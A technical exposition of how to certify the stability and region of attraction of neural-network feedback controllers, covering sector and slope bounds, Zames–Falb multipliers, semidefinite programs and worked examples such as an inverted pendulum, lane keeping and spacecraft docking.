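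(Δw − mΔv)(LΔv − Δw) ≥ 0

If the graph of a slope-restricted nonlinearity passes through the origin, taking the origin as one of the two points in the slope condition gives a sector bound from m to L. Turner (2021) points out in *Zames-Falb Multipliers* that the converse is generally false, so a nonlinearity that satisfies the sector bound may not satisfy the slope restriction.

Suppose a motor with an overload switch delivers exactly the commanded force for commands up to 1 and no force for commands above 1. The ratio w/v of output to command is always 1 or 0, so the motor lies in the sector from 0 to 1, as does a motor that saturates at 1. But between the commands 1 and 1.1, the output of the motor with the switch drops from 1 to 0, an average slope of −10. A slope restriction rules out this behavior, whereas a certificate that uses only the sector has to hold for it too.

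The lower slope m can be negative. For example, dry friction in a joint often drops as the joint starts to move, so the graph of friction against speed slopes down at first and then up.

### Local bounds

On the interval from −r to r, tanh lies in the local sector [tanh(r)/r, 1], and its slope is at least 1 − tanh²(r), which it reaches at the ends of the interval. The values below are rounded down so that they remain valid lower bounds.

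| r | Lower sector bound | Lower slope bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.924 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 0.761 | 0.419 |
| 2 | 0.482 | 0.070 |

The slope bound falls faster because the tangent at the end of the interval is flatter than the line from the origin to the same point.

Shrinking the input interval around zero does not tighten the slope bounds for the ReLU function, max(0, v), since its slope is 0 on one side of zero and 1 on the other. If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is exactly linear and needs no bound. Unlike tanh, ReLU has an output w for which both w and w − v are always non-negative. Any product of such quantities from different neurons is also non-negative, which gives another valid constraint. *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers* (2022) builds multipliers for ReLU networks, and Richardson, Turner and colleagues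 (2024), in *Strengthened stability analysis of discrete-time Lurie systems involving ReLU neural networks*, use ReLU-specific constraints to strengthen the circle and Popov criteria.

### From one layer to the next

A local bound requires a range for the input of every neuron, including those deep inside the network. Yin and colleagues choose a range for the first layer and calculate the rest. Because tanh is increasing, the ends of a neuron's input range give the ends of its output range. Let c be the vector of midpoints of the first layer's output ranges and r the vector of their half-widths. A neuron in the next layer with weights y and bias b then has an input between

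yᵀc + b − Σ|yⱼ|rⱼ and yᵀc + b + Σ|yⱼ|rⱼ

Repeating the step covers the whole network.

For example, let the inputs of two first-layer neurons stay within ±0.6, so their tanh outputs w₁ and w₂ stay within ±0.537. If a second-layer neuron receives 2w₁ − 1.5w₂ + 0.1, its input lies within 1.88 of 0.1. If all first-layer inputs are zero at the equilibrium, the second-layer neuron's equilibrium input is v\* = 0.1, so its sector must be centred on (0.1, tanh(0.1)) rather than the origin. Yin and colleagues call this an offset local sector. Its lower bound is the smaller of the slopes from the centre to the two ends of the range, here 0.459.

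The calculation treats w₁ and w₂ as independent, although both depend on the same plant state. If the two first-layer neurons have the same input, then w₁ = w₂, and the second-layer input stays within 0.27 of 0.1. The calculated range is then seven times too wide, and the correct lower sector bound is 0.94. Such errors can build up with depth, so a network may fail the test because of loose ranges even if its loop is very stable.

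### The pendulum of Yin, Seiler and Arcak

Yin and colleagues train a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons to balance an inverted pendulum. Gravity pulls the pendulum over with a torque proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle from upright. They write sin θ = θ − q, keep θ in the nominal plant and put the remainder into a block:

q = θ − sin θ

The ratio q/θ is 1 − sin(θ)/θ and the slope of q is 1 − cos θ. Both are zero when the pendulum is upright and grow with |θ|. For |θ| up to 0.73 radians (42 degrees), Yin and colleagues give the sector [0, 0.087] and the slope range [0, 0.2548]. The upper slope is closer to 0.25483, so a strict proof should round it up to 0.2549. The sector is about a third as wide as the slope range, so it adds information that the slope restriction lacks, and Yin and colleagues use both.

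The motor saturates at 0.7 newton-metres. If ū is the largest command the network can give within the assumed ranges, saturation lies in the sector from 0.7/ū to 1. The analysis uses only local sectors for the activation functions, assuming first-layer inputs between −0.1 and 0.1. This range and the limit on θ are assumptions at first, and the certificate is valid only if the computed region of attraction lies inside both.

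These bounds hold only if the strength of gravity's torque is known exactly. If the torque were 1% stronger than modelled, q would have a slope of −0.01 near upright, outside the stated range. Allowing for a torque up to 5% stronger or weaker widens the sector to [−0.05, 0.133] and the slope range to [−0.05, 0.293].

### Saturation in the one-neuron loop

Suppose the motor in the one-neuron loop delivers a force of at most 2:

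dx/dt = x − sat(3 tanh(x)), where sat clips its input to the range from −2 to 2

The limit has no effect while |x| is below 0.80, because the command is then smaller than 2. For larger positive x the equation becomes dx/dt = x − 2, so the state falls if x is below 2 and grows if x is above 2. Negative x behaves the same way with the signs reversed. The exact region of attraction therefore shrinks from 2.98 to 2. Retraining the network cannot enlarge it, because no command makes this motor push harder than 2.

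Local sectors give the same answer. For |x| ≤ r, with r above 0.80, the output of tanh is at least tanh(r)/r times its input. The command is at most 3 tanh(r), so the motor delivers at least the fraction 2/(3 tanh(r)) of it. The motor therefore pulls the state back with a force of at least

3 · tanh(r)/r · 2/(3 tanh(r)) · |x| = (2/r)|x|

This exceeds the plant's push |x| whenever r is below 2. Suitable multipliers for the semidefinite test also exist for every such r, so the test adds no conservatism here, because both functions are weakest at the edge of the interval. In a larger network, different neurons can be weakest in different states, and the product of their lower bounds then describes a controller weaker than the real one.

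Slope bounds would not have been enough here, because saturation has slope 0 beyond its limit. Its slope range is therefore [0, 1], which also includes a motor that produces no output.

### Comparing a function with its own past

A sector bound applies to each instant separately, so it allows a neuron to respond like tanh at one step and like a weaker function at the next. Zames–Falb multipliers use the fact that the function stays the same over time. R. O'Shea proposed them, and George Zames and Peter Falb worked out the mathematics in 1968.

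Start with an increasing function through the origin. Let its input and output at step k be v(k) and w(k), and let F(v) be the area under its graph from 0 to v. When the input moves from v(k−1) to v(k),

w(k) · (v(k) − v(k−1)) ≥ F(v(k)) − F(v(k−1))

The left side is the signed area of a rectangle whose height is the output at the end of the move. If the output is positive and the input rises, the graph is highest at the end of the move, so the rectangle covers the whole area under it. If the input falls, the graph is lowest at the end, so the rectangle is no larger than the area under the graph. Both sides are negative in this case, so the left side is still at least as large as the right. Similar reasoning works for negative outputs.

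Now add up the inequalities from k = 0 to N, with the input at zero before the start. On the right, each F cancels against the next, leaving only F(v(N)), which is never negative. So

Σ w(k) · (v(k) − v(k−1)) ≥ 0 for every N

This is a hard constraint, so a region-of-attraction proof can use it. Turner gives the continuous-time derivation, which compares the input at time t with the input at any earlier or later time.

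For slopes between m and L, define two new signals:

a = Lv − w and b = w − mv

Both rise or stay level when v rises, so b is an increasing function of a, and the same argument gives

Σ b(k) · (a(k) − a(k−1)) ≥ 0

This is called the off-by-one constraint because it compares values one step apart. It excludes the motor with the overload switch. Let m = 0 and L = 1, and let the command v alternate between 1 and 1.1. The output w then alternates between 1 and 0, and a = v − w alternates between 0 and 1.1. Each time the command returns to 1, the sum changes by 1 · (0 − 1.1). The sum therefore falls by 1.1 every two steps and soon becomes negative, although the sector inequality holds throughout.

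Yin and colleagues apply the off-by-one constraint to q in the pendulum example and to the activation functions in the steering example, where it enlarges the certified region. The constraint adds one filter state for each function it describes, so applying it to a network with 64 neurons adds 64 rows and columns to the matrix P.

### The full family of multipliers

A function can also be compared with its value two, three or more steps earlier, and a solver can mix these comparisons:

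Σ b(k) · (a(k) − Σⱼ hⱼ a(k−j)) ≥ 0, with hⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ hⱼ ≤ 1

The solver chooses the weights hⱼ. Setting them all to zero gives the sector inequality, and setting h₁ = 1 and the rest to zero gives the off-by-one constraint.

If φ is odd, meaning φ(−v) = −φ(v), the weights hⱼ can also be negative, as long as Σ|hⱼ| ≤ 1. This helps with tanh but not with ReLU, which is not odd. A bias can remove this advantage for tanh too. For example, around an equilibrium input of 0.1, the shifted function tanh(0.1 + v) − tanh(0.1) is not odd in v.

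Neurons with the same activation function can also be compared at the same instant, because the neuron with the larger input cannot have the smaller output. *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers* describes these comparisons with doubly hyperdominant matrices, which have non-positive off-diagonal entries and non-negative row and column sums. Biases cause a similar problem here, because if two neurons have different equilibrium inputs, their deviations from equilibrium no longer follow the same function.

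### Acausal multipliers

The index j may also be negative, so that a(k−j) is a future value. A multiplier that uses future values is called acausal or noncausal. Future values help because we prove stability by using the multiplier to shift the phase of the loop's response, and some loops need a phase delay. The comparison with the previous step, 1 − h·e^(−jω) with a positive weight h, advances the phase at every frequency between 0 and π. The comparison with the next step, 1 − h·e^(jω), delays it.

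A loop studied by Kharitenko shows the difference:

s(k+1) = −1.8 s(k) − 0.9 s(k−1) + φ(y(k))

y(k) = 1.1 s(k) + 0.6 s(k−1)

The slopes of φ lie between 0 and κ, and we want to know how large κ can be while the loop remains stable. If φ multiplies its input by a constant, the loop is stable for constants from 0 to 2.17.

| Constraints on φ | Largest certified κ |
|---|---|
| Sector only (circle criterion) | 0.22 |
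| Sector and comparison with the previous step | 0.22 |
| Sector and comparison with the next step | 0.33 |
| All Zames–Falb multipliers for functions that need not be odd | 1.84 |

Looking one step ahead raises the limit by half, but looking one step back doesn't improve it. Most of the gain comes from longer comparisons. *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* (2018) shows that a finite number of weights can always replace a more complicated Zames–Falb multiplier in discrete time.

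A proof that follows the state forward in time may seem unable to use future values. But multiplying today's b by tomorrow's a is the same as multiplying yesterday's b by today's a, only one step later. The constraint then becomes

Σ a(k) · (b(k) − b(k−1)) ≥ 0 for every N

which uses only stored values and is again hard. A filter that stores past values of both a and b can therefore represent comparisons in both directions.

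Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues (2021), in *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities*, use acausal Zames–Falb multipliers to describe the activation functions of a network in feedback with a linear plant. *Robust Stability of Neural Feedback Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (2025) credits their method with stronger stability guarantees and potentially larger regions of attraction. The multipliers make the certificate less conservative by describing the known activation functions more precisely, without further assumptions about the plant.

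### Whether the test is exact

Joaquin Carrasco conjectured that the Zames–Falb test never fails on a loop that is stable for every allowed function, but for years nobody knew whether this was true. Zhang, Carrasco and Heath (2020), in *Duality bounds for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers*, strengthened the case by finding, in all their examples, only a small gap between the gains at which a search found a multiplier and the gains at which they could prove that none exists. *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers* (2021) still called the conjecture unsolved and proposed a set of nonlinear multipliers as a way to disprove it.

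Kharitenko disproved the conjecture in discrete time in July 2026, using the loop above. Zames–Falb multipliers certify the loop as stable only up to κ ≈ 1.8408, but a stronger test certifies it up to 2.1466. An allowed function is known to destabilise the loop from 2.1471, so the stronger test's limit is close to exact.

The new test takes several successive inputs, adds zero to the list and sorts it. An increasing function through the origin keeps the outputs in the same order. For each possible order, the gaps between neighbouring values are non-negative, so any quadratic expression in these gaps that is non-negative for non-negative gaps gives a valid constraint. Such expressions can include products of two inputs or two outputs, while Zames–Falb constraints for increasing functions contain only products of an input and an output. A small two-step example, which Kharitenko credits to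 ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, was the first sign that these extra products matter.

Kharitenko also gives an exact certificate in rational numbers for κ = 2, so the conclusion does not depend on rounding in the solver. However, the computation grows quickly with the number of samples. Five successive samples and zero can be sorted in 720 ways, and six samples and zero in 5,040. The test also handles only one function, while a network has one for every neuron. Zames–Falb multipliers therefore remain the practical choice for networks, but their failure no longer suggests that a loop is unstable.

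Khong and Su (2020), in *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of the Zames-Falb Multipliers for Bounded Operators*, argued for continuous time that constraints outside the Zames–Falb family give no further benefit, because this family already describes monotone functions completely. Kharitenko's example shows that this reasoning fails in discrete time. Even if the constraints together exclude every non-monotone function, the test requires one weighted sum of them that works for all signals, and such a sum may not exist.

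### Functions that change over time

Comparing a function's values at different times is valid only if the function stays the same. Activation functions meet this condition, since a deployed network computes the same tanh every time. Plant functions may not, because a motor's force limit can fall as its battery drains, and friction changes with temperature.

A Zames–Falb multiplier can certify an unstable loop when the nonlinearity φ varies with time, as Kharitenko's loop shows. Suppose φ multiplies its input by 1 at one step and by 0 at the next five, then repeats. Its slope always lies between 0 and 1, well below the Zames–Falb limit of 1.84, and the loop is stable for every constant gain between 0 and 1. With the switching, however, the state grows by about 35% every six steps.

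The sector inequality holds at each instant, so it remains valid for a function that changes over time but stays in the sector. For this loop, it certifies every κ up to 0.22, even when the function switches.

*Multipliers for nonlinearities with monotone bounds* (2020) offers a middle way for functions that are not monotone themselves but stay between monotone bounds. It also covers functions that are nearly odd, such as a motor that saturates at slightly different forces in the two directions. For a fixed, monotone function of this kind, the positive weights h⁺ and the sizes h⁻ of the negative weights must satisfy

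Σh⁺ + B Σh⁻ < 1

where B measures the asymmetry and equals 1 for an odd function.

### Backlash and hysteresis

Backlash is the play between gear teeth. When the motor reverses, the load stays still until the teeth cross the gap. If the gap is 2c wide, the load's position w stays within c of the motor's position v, and the load moves only when the motor pushes it.

No sector centred on zero contains this behaviour, because w can be nonzero when v is zero. Its gain has no finite bound either. If the motor moves from 0 to 2c and back, the load stays at c for ever, so an input of finite energy produces an output of infinite energy. Khong and Su extend the Zames–Falb theory to some blocks with memory, but only those with finite gain.

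Part of the theory still works. Let c = 1 and let the motor swing between −2 and 2 in steps of 1. Once the motion repeats, the sum of w(k)·(v(k) − v(k−1)) falls by 2 in every cycle, so the comparison with the previous input is invalid. But the load moves up only when the motor is above it and down only when the motor is below it. It follows that

Σ v(k) · (w(k) − w(k−1)) ≥ 0 for every N

if the load starts at zero, so the comparison with the previous output remains valid.

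| Block | Sector inequality | Σ w(k)·(v(k) − v(k−1)) ≥ 0 | Σ v(k)·(w(k) − w(k−1)) ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed increasing function | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Increasing function that changes over time | Valid if it stays in the sector | Not valid in general | Not valid in general |
| Backlash | Valid only for changes in position | Not valid | Valid |

The sector inequality holds for changes in position because, at each step, the load moves in the same direction as the motor and no further than the motor does. To use it, an engineer has to rewrite the plant in terms of these changes. A simpler option is to treat the difference w − v as a disturbance of size at most c. The certificate then proves only that the state reaches a neighbourhood of the target, as with any model error that does not vanish at the target.

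A response with hysteresis follows different curves when the input rises and when it falls. A magnetic actuator that keeps some force after its current returns to zero violates the sector inequality for the same reason as backlash. The device determines which time comparison is valid. In the simplest model of friction before a contact slips, the force rises in proportion to displacement up to a limit, then drops as soon as the motion reverses. For this model, the comparison with the previous input is valid, but the one with the previous output is not. An engineer who is unsure can compute both sums from a recorded cycle of the device. A sum that keeps falling from cycle to cycle rules out the corresponding constraint, but a sum that stays positive in a few tests does not prove it.

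## How to compute the certificate for a trained network

Quadratic inequalities can describe the error in the plant model, the delay, the saturating actuator and the activation functions. To compute a certificate, the engineer scales these inequalities by suitable multipliers, adds them, and checks that the sum forces the state towards the target. The robust stability theorem of Yin and colleagues turns this computation into one semidefinite program for a network whose weights are fixed.

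### The procedure

1. Isolate the activation functions, with inputs v and outputs w. If the network sees only measurements y = Cx, replace its first weight matrix W by WC.
2. Make sure that the origin is an equilibrium. In their pendulum example, Yin and colleagues fix all biases at zero during training for this purpose.
3. Choose a bound δ on the inputs of the first layer, calculate the resulting ranges for the later layers, and find a local sector from αᵢ to βᵢ for each neuron.
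4. Attach the filter of each IQC to the input and output of its block. The filters have a state ψ of their own, which joins the plant state x in a longer vector ζ = (x, ψ).
5. Solve the semidefinite program for a matrix P and the multipliers.
6. Read off the certified region. It is the ellipsoid xᵀPₓx ≤ 1, where Pₓ is the upper-left block of P that belongs to x.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for other values of δ.

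The last step is necessary because a small δ confines the ellipsoid to states that keep the first-layer inputs small, while a large δ may make the sectors so wide that the program has no solution. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of δ values and keeping the largest ellipsoid. Every ellipsoid found this way is a valid region for the same set of plants, so their union is too.

### The main inequality

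Collect the extended state, the activation outputs and the output of the uncertainty block in one vector s = (ζ, w, q). Every other signal is a known linear function of s:

next state ζ⁺ = Fs, current state ζ = Es, filter output r = Hs

βv − w = J₁s and w − αv = J₂s, entry by entry

The program looks for a positive definite P, a diagonal matrix Λ with non-negative entries and a matrix M from the family of valid multipliers for Δ, such that

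FᵀPF − EᵀPE + J₁ᵀΛJ₂ + J₂ᵀΛJ₁ + HᵀMH ≺ 0

| Term | Value for signals in the real loop | Role |
|---|---|---|
| FᵀPF − EᵀPE | Change of V = ζᵀPζ in one step | Must turn out negative |
| J₁ᵀΛJ₂ + J₂ᵀΛJ₁ | Never negative while every v is in its range | Brings in the activation functions |
| HᵀMH | Sum over time never negative | Brings in Δ |

P, Λ and M all enter linearly, so the search is convex. A second set of inequalities, one for each first-layer neuron i, keeps the ellipsoid inside the region where the sectors hold:

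WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ δ²

Here Wᵢ is the neuron's row of weights, with zeros added for the filter states. The largest value of Wᵢζ on the ellipsoid ζᵀPζ ≤ 1 is √(WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ), so the neuron's input stays within δ for every state in the ellipsoid. These inequalities also fix the size of the ellipsoid. The main inequality still holds when P, Λ and M are scaled down by the same factor, so the ellipsoid can grow until some first-layer input reaches its bound.

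Yin and colleagues choose the solution with the smallest trace of Pₓ. The trace is the sum of 1/aᵢ² over the ellipsoid's semi-axes aᵢ, so minimising it mainly avoids short axes. Maximising the volume would mean minimising the determinant of Pₓ, which isn't a convex problem. The trace adds terms from states with different units, such as metres and radians, so the solution changes if the engineer measures an angle in degrees instead of radians. For this reason, it makes sense to scale each state by the range that matters in practice before solving.

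### Why the state stays in the ellipsoid

Multiplying the main inequality by s on both sides gives, for some small ε > 0,

V(k+1) − V(k) + (sector terms) + r(k)ᵀMr(k) ≤ −ε|ζ(k)|²

Suppose the state has been in the ellipsoid from step 0 to step N. The second set of inequalities then keeps every activation input in its range, so the sector terms are non-negative. The hard IQC makes the sum of the terms rᵀMr non-negative. Adding up all the steps leaves

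V(N+1) ≤ V(0) − ε Σ |ζ(k)|², summed from k = 0 to N

Since V(0) ≤ 1, V(N+1) is at most 1, so the state is still in the ellipsoid at step N+1. By induction, it never leaves. The sum of |ζ(k)|² can't exceed V(0)/ε however long the loop runs, so the state converges to zero.

V can rise for a while, though never above its starting value, because a block with memory can return energy it stored earlier and make rᵀMr temporarily negative. The proof assumes that Δ starts with no stored energy, so an engineer can't apply the proof from the middle of a run, even if the state is well inside the ellipsoid.

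### A certificate by hand

In the one-neuron loop, let the actuator have an error with gain at most 0.3:

dx/dt = x + u + q, with u = −3w, w = tanh(x) and q = Δ(u)

The theorem is in discrete time, but the continuous-time version has the same structure, with dV/dt in place of the one-step change and integrals in place of sums. Take V = x² and the bound |x| ≤ 2, on which tanh lies in the sector from 0.482 to 1. The three ingredients are

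dV/dt = 2x² − 6xw + 2xq

8(w − 0.482x)(x − w), never negative

2.33(0.81w² − q²), with a non-negative integral

The factor 0.81 is 0.3² · 3², because the error is at most 0.3 times a command of size 3|w|. The three lines add up to

−0.024x² − 6.11(w − 0.479x)² − 2.33(q − 0.429x)²

which is negative unless all three signals are zero. So V never exceeds its starting value, and every state that starts within 2.0 of the target returns to it.

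Raising the multiplier puts more weight on the limit on q but also adds more of the term 0.81w², and 2.33 balances the two. With the best multiplier, the test works for every r with tanh(r)/r > 1/2.1, which means r below 2.03. No test could do better, because a motor that always delivers 70% of the command gives dx/dt = x − 2.1 tanh(x), which is zero at x = 2.03.

For errors of gain β, the same calculation certifies the region |x| ≤ r if

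β < 1 − r/(3 tanh(r))

At r = 1 the loop tolerates an error of 56%. The tolerance falls to 30% at r = 2.03 and to zero at r = 2.98. A curve like this is more informative than a single certificate, especially if the bound on Δ is in doubt. The bound of 0.3, like every flat bound below 2/3, excludes actuator lags.

Suppose the motor also saturates at a force of 2, with an error of gain 0.3 applied to the saturated force. For |x| ≤ r, with r above 0.80, the ratio of the saturated force to x lies between 2/r and 3. In the worst case, the motor delivers 70% of the maximum force of 2, or 1.4, and the test certifies every r below 1.40.

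| Differences from the model | Certified region |
|---|---|
| Saturation at 2 | Below 2.00 |
| Error of gain 0.3 | Below 2.03 |
| Both | Below 1.40 |

All the differences that can occur together have to be in the same program. An engineer who certified the two differences separately and kept the states common to both regions would declare x = 1.5 safe, but if the motor has both faults, the state there grows at a rate of 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1.

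The position of a block in the loop also matters. If the 30% loss comes before the limiter, a motor with a constant loss still brings back every state below 2.00, because the weakened command is large enough to saturate the limiter.

### The vehicle experiment

The four states in the steering example of Yin and colleagues are a car's distance from the lane edge, its heading error, and the rates of change of both. The car drives at 28 metres per second. A network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, trained by reinforcement learning, sets the steering angle. The analysis includes the saturation and the 10% actuator error introduced earlier, and assumes the error is linear and time-invariant.

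They solve the program twice with δ = 0.6. The first run uses only local sectors to describe the activation functions, and the second adds the off-by-one constraints.

| | Sectors only | With off-by-one constraints |
|---|---|---|
| trace(Pₓ) | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| det(Pₓ⁻¹) | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Largest δ with a solution | 0.67 | 1.4 |

The volume of the region is proportional to the square root of the determinant, not to the determinant itself, as Yin and colleagues state. The determinant grew by a factor of 3.4, so the volume grew by a factor of about 1.85. If that growth were spread evenly over the four axes, each would be 17% longer. This gain is useful but smaller than it looks from the determinants.

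The last row of the table may matter more. The first-layer sectors run from 0.87 to 1 at δ = 0.67 and from 0.63 to 1 at δ = 1.4, so the off-by-one constraints let the program handle a much coarser description of each neuron. The table compares regions only at δ = 0.6, so the best region over all δ could be even larger.

The analysis sets the road's curvature to zero, so the certificate applies only to a straight road. A constant curve would move the equilibrium away from the origin, which the theorem doesn't allow. During training, the curvature varied at every step, up to that of a circle of radius 200 metres.

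Yin and colleagues list time delay among the differences their theorem can handle, but neither the pendulum nor the vehicle example includes one. The actuator error in the vehicle example doesn't cover a delay, since even a one-step delay causes errors of up to 200% for fast signals. They didn't test how much adding a delay to the analysis would shrink the certified region of a trained network.

### What the computation costs

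The off-by-one constraints add one row and one column to P for each neuron. If the other blocks need no filters, P grows from 4 rows in the first vehicle run to 68 in the second, and its unknowns increase from 10 to 2,346. With the same constraints on two layers of 256 neurons, P would have about 133,000 unknowns.

Leaving out the off-by-one constraints keeps P small, but Λ still has an entry and the main inequality still has a row for every neuron. Either way, the program soon becomes too large for a deep network.

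Solvers can't enforce a strict inequality, so Yin and colleagues replace "≺ 0" with "⪯ −10⁻⁶ I". The solver's answer is still approximate, so a careful engineer substitutes the returned P, Λ and M into all the inequalities and checks that the eigenvalues have the right sign by more than the rounding error.

The program is much smaller if the test ignores the individual neurons. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, describe the whole controller by limits on its partial derivatives, that is, on how strongly each command may react to each measurement. Their test never uses the weights, so its certificate remains valid while a network is still learning, as long as the derivatives stay within the limits. However, the certificate has to hold for every controller within those limits. The test also requires the linear part of the plant to be stable, which rules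 out the one-neuron loop unless a linear controller stabilises the plant first.

### Comparing two trajectories in a deep network

In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) aim to use the weights of every layer while keeping the final inequalities small. They compare two trajectories of the same loop instead of one trajectory with an equilibrium. This helps when the network has biases, because the equilibrium may then be hard to locate, may move when Δ changes, or may not exist.

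Write δh for the difference between the outputs of a layer in the two trajectories. Since all activation slopes lie between 0 and 1, the layers satisfy

δhₗᵀ Λₗ (Wₗ δhₗ₋₁ − δhₗ) ≥ 0

for every diagonal Λₗ with non-negative entries. The biases cancel in the differences. The constraint holds for all inputs, so the method needs no first-layer bound and its guarantees apply to every starting state. A matching incremental IQC describes Δ.

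If the resulting program has a solution, any two trajectories without outside disturbances approach each other. With disturbances d and d′, the outputs e and e′ satisfy, over every finite horizon,

Σ |e − e′|² ≤ g² Σ |d − d′|² + a term that depends on the two starting states

The incremental gain g bounds how much a change in the disturbance, such as a stronger gust, can change the loop's behaviour.

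The method works only if the rest of the loop is stable on its own for every admissible Δ, because the layer constraints also allow a network with a constant output, whose differences are all zero. A network that has to stabilise an unstable plant, as in the one-neuron loop or the inverted pendulum, can't be certified this way, however well it works. Wang and colleagues' spacecraft example meets this condition because a linear controller already stabilises the spacecraft and the network only adds a correction.

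### Splitting the large inequality

The full program of Wang and colleagues has a row for every neuron in the network. They split it in two with a single quadratic statement about the whole network. If ξ collects everything that enters the network and the plant (the extended state, the output of Δ and the disturbance), and w is the network's output, the statement is

δξᵀY₁δξ + 2δξᵀY₃δw + δwᵀY₂δw ≤ 0

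One inequality involves only the network and proves the statement. The other involves only the plant and Δ, and proves stability for every network that satisfies the statement. The two add up to the full inequality, and any solution of the full inequality yields suitable matrices Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃, so the split itself does not make the test more conservative.

The small-gain test uses the special case Y₁ = −I, Y₂ = I/L and Y₃ = 0. The statement then reads |δw|² ≤ L|δξ|², which bounds the network's Lipschitz constant by √L. This limits how strongly the network reacts but not in which direction. The matrix Y₃ adds the direction, as a plant with one state shows:

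x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k)

Suppose the slope of the network lies between −1 and 0, so it always pushes against the change in the state. The small-gain test fails, because the plant has gain 2 and the network may have gain 1. But a slope between −1 and 0 also means that δw² + δxδw ≤ 0. With V = δx², the change in one step is

(0.5δx + δw)² − δx² = −0.75δx² + (δxδw + δw²) ≤ −0.75δx²

so the distance between two trajectories at least halves at every step.

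The network's half of the split still has a row for every neuron. To shrink it, Wang and colleagues first run an existing algorithm for bounding Lipschitz constants, which supplies the multipliers Λₗ of all layers except the last. With these fixed, they eliminate the layers one at a time, starting from the input. Each elimination condenses a layer into a matrix that they pass on to the next:

Ξₗ₊₁ = −2Λₗ − ΛₗWₗΞₗ⁻¹WₗᵀΛₗ, starting from Ξ₁ = Y₁

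In the first layer, Wₗ also includes the map from ξ to the network's input. A second recursion of the same kind carries Y₃ through the layers. This leaves two inequalities whose size depends on the plant, the filters and the widths of the last two layers, but not on the network's depth.

Fixing the multipliers in advance does lose something, because the Lipschitz algorithm chooses them without considering the plant. Wang and colleagues recover much of the loss by alternating between three steps:

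1. Compute the multipliers of the earlier layers for the current Y₁.
2. Hold them fixed and solve for P, Y₂, Y₃ and the last layer's multipliers.
3. Hold the network's multipliers, Y₂ and Y₃ fixed and improve Y₁ and P.

The algorithm returns CERTIFIED as soon as it finds a solution. In the experiments, it returns UNKNOWN if it hasn't found one after ten rounds. UNKNOWN doesn't mean that the full program is infeasible, since the alternation may miss a solution. Some rounds may make no progress, because step 1 minimises a Lipschitz bound rather than the violation of the plant's inequality.

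### Trajectories that agree without settling

Two trajectories can approach each other without approaching a fixed point. Wang and colleagues prove this with a loop in which the network's output is a constant b and Δ multiplies the state by 0.1 and 0.2 in turn:

x(k+1) = 0.6x(k) + b for odd k, and 0.7x(k) + b for even k

The inequality has a solution for this loop, and the distance between any two trajectories shrinks by 58% every two steps. But with b = 1, every trajectory ends up alternating between 2.76 and 2.93.

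The oscillation can occur only if Δ changes over time. If Δ is a fixed function without memory, shifting a trajectory by one step gives another trajectory of the same loop. The distance between consecutive states then shrinks geometrically, so the state converges.

Wang and colleagues give two further results for a general Δ. First, if one trajectory converges, all trajectories converge to the same point. With zero biases and no disturbance, for example, one trajectory stays at the origin, so all the others converge to it. Second, every trajectory stays bounded if the IQC for Δ also holds with weights that grow exponentially over time, which is a slightly stronger requirement. An engineer who needs the state to reach a particular target must therefore still show that the target is an equilibrium for every admissible Δ.

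### Measured gains and run times

Wang and colleagues used a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory to test the method on two artificial plants, with networks of 20 to 5,000 layers and 50 neurons per layer. The table shows upper bounds on the incremental gain for the five-state plant, where lower is better. Among the Lipschitz algorithms, EP-LipSDP is more accurate than ECLipsE-GC but needs more memory and time.

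| Method | 20 layers | 60 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 7.76 | 7.68 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Split program, EP-LipSDP | 7.91 | 7.75 | 7.98 | Out of memory |
| Small gain, EP-LipSDP | 9.82 | 9.20 | 9.72 | Out of memory |
| Split program, ECLipsE-GC | 8.85 | 8.54 | 8.75 | 7.72 |
| Small gain, ECLipsE-GC | 10.74 | 10.73 | 11.40 | 10.29 |

On networks small enough for the full program to run, the split program with EP-LipSDP removes more than 90% of the small-gain test's excess. The full program fails on networks with 80 or more layers (4,000 or more neurons). A variant of it that breaks the large matrix into overlapping smaller ones gives the same bounds and fails at the same depth.

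The alternation can't make up for a poor starting point. For the one-state plant with a 100-layer network, the split program with the loosest Lipschitz algorithm gives a bound of 10.32, while the plain small-gain test with EP-LipSDP gives 7.35.

According to Wang and colleagues, the split program takes about as long as the small-gain test. At 5,000 layers, ECLipsE, which solves one small semidefinite program per layer, didn't finish within an hour. Their timings are for a single run at the final value of the gain, but finding that value takes many runs, in steps of 0.01, so the total time is much longer. They measured the times on networks with 20 neurons per layer and at most 120 layers, which are smaller than the networks they used to measure accuracy.

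The spacecraft example is closer to an actual controller. A 12-kilogram spacecraft approaches another, and a network with two layers of 256 neurons and an output layer of 2 corrects the linear controller. Each of the two thrusters may be up to 5% stronger or weaker than modelled.

| Method | Rows in the main inequality | Bound on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 522 | 1.15 |
| Split program, EP-LipSDP | 266 | 1.23 |
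| Small gain, EP-LipSDP | 10 | 1.79 |

For a wide network with few layers like this one, the split only halves the size of the main inequality, and the full program is still feasible and more accurate. Most trained controllers in this literature have two or three layers, so the method's advantage for deep networks matters mainly for future designs or for loops in which a deep network processes the measurements.

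### Finding out why a program is infeasible

When the solver reports that no solution exists, the cause may be the controller, the bound on Δ or the description of the activation functions. A few faster computations can show which one it is.

| Computation | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of the nominal loop, linearised at the target | The network doesn't stabilise the model itself |
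| The program with a very small δ | The bound on Δ is too large, or its multipliers are too crude |
| The program with the intended δ and no Δ | The sectors or the calculated ranges are too loose, or the region is too ambitious |
| The intended program with the bound on Δ reduced in steps | The largest error that this description can certify lies below the last failure |

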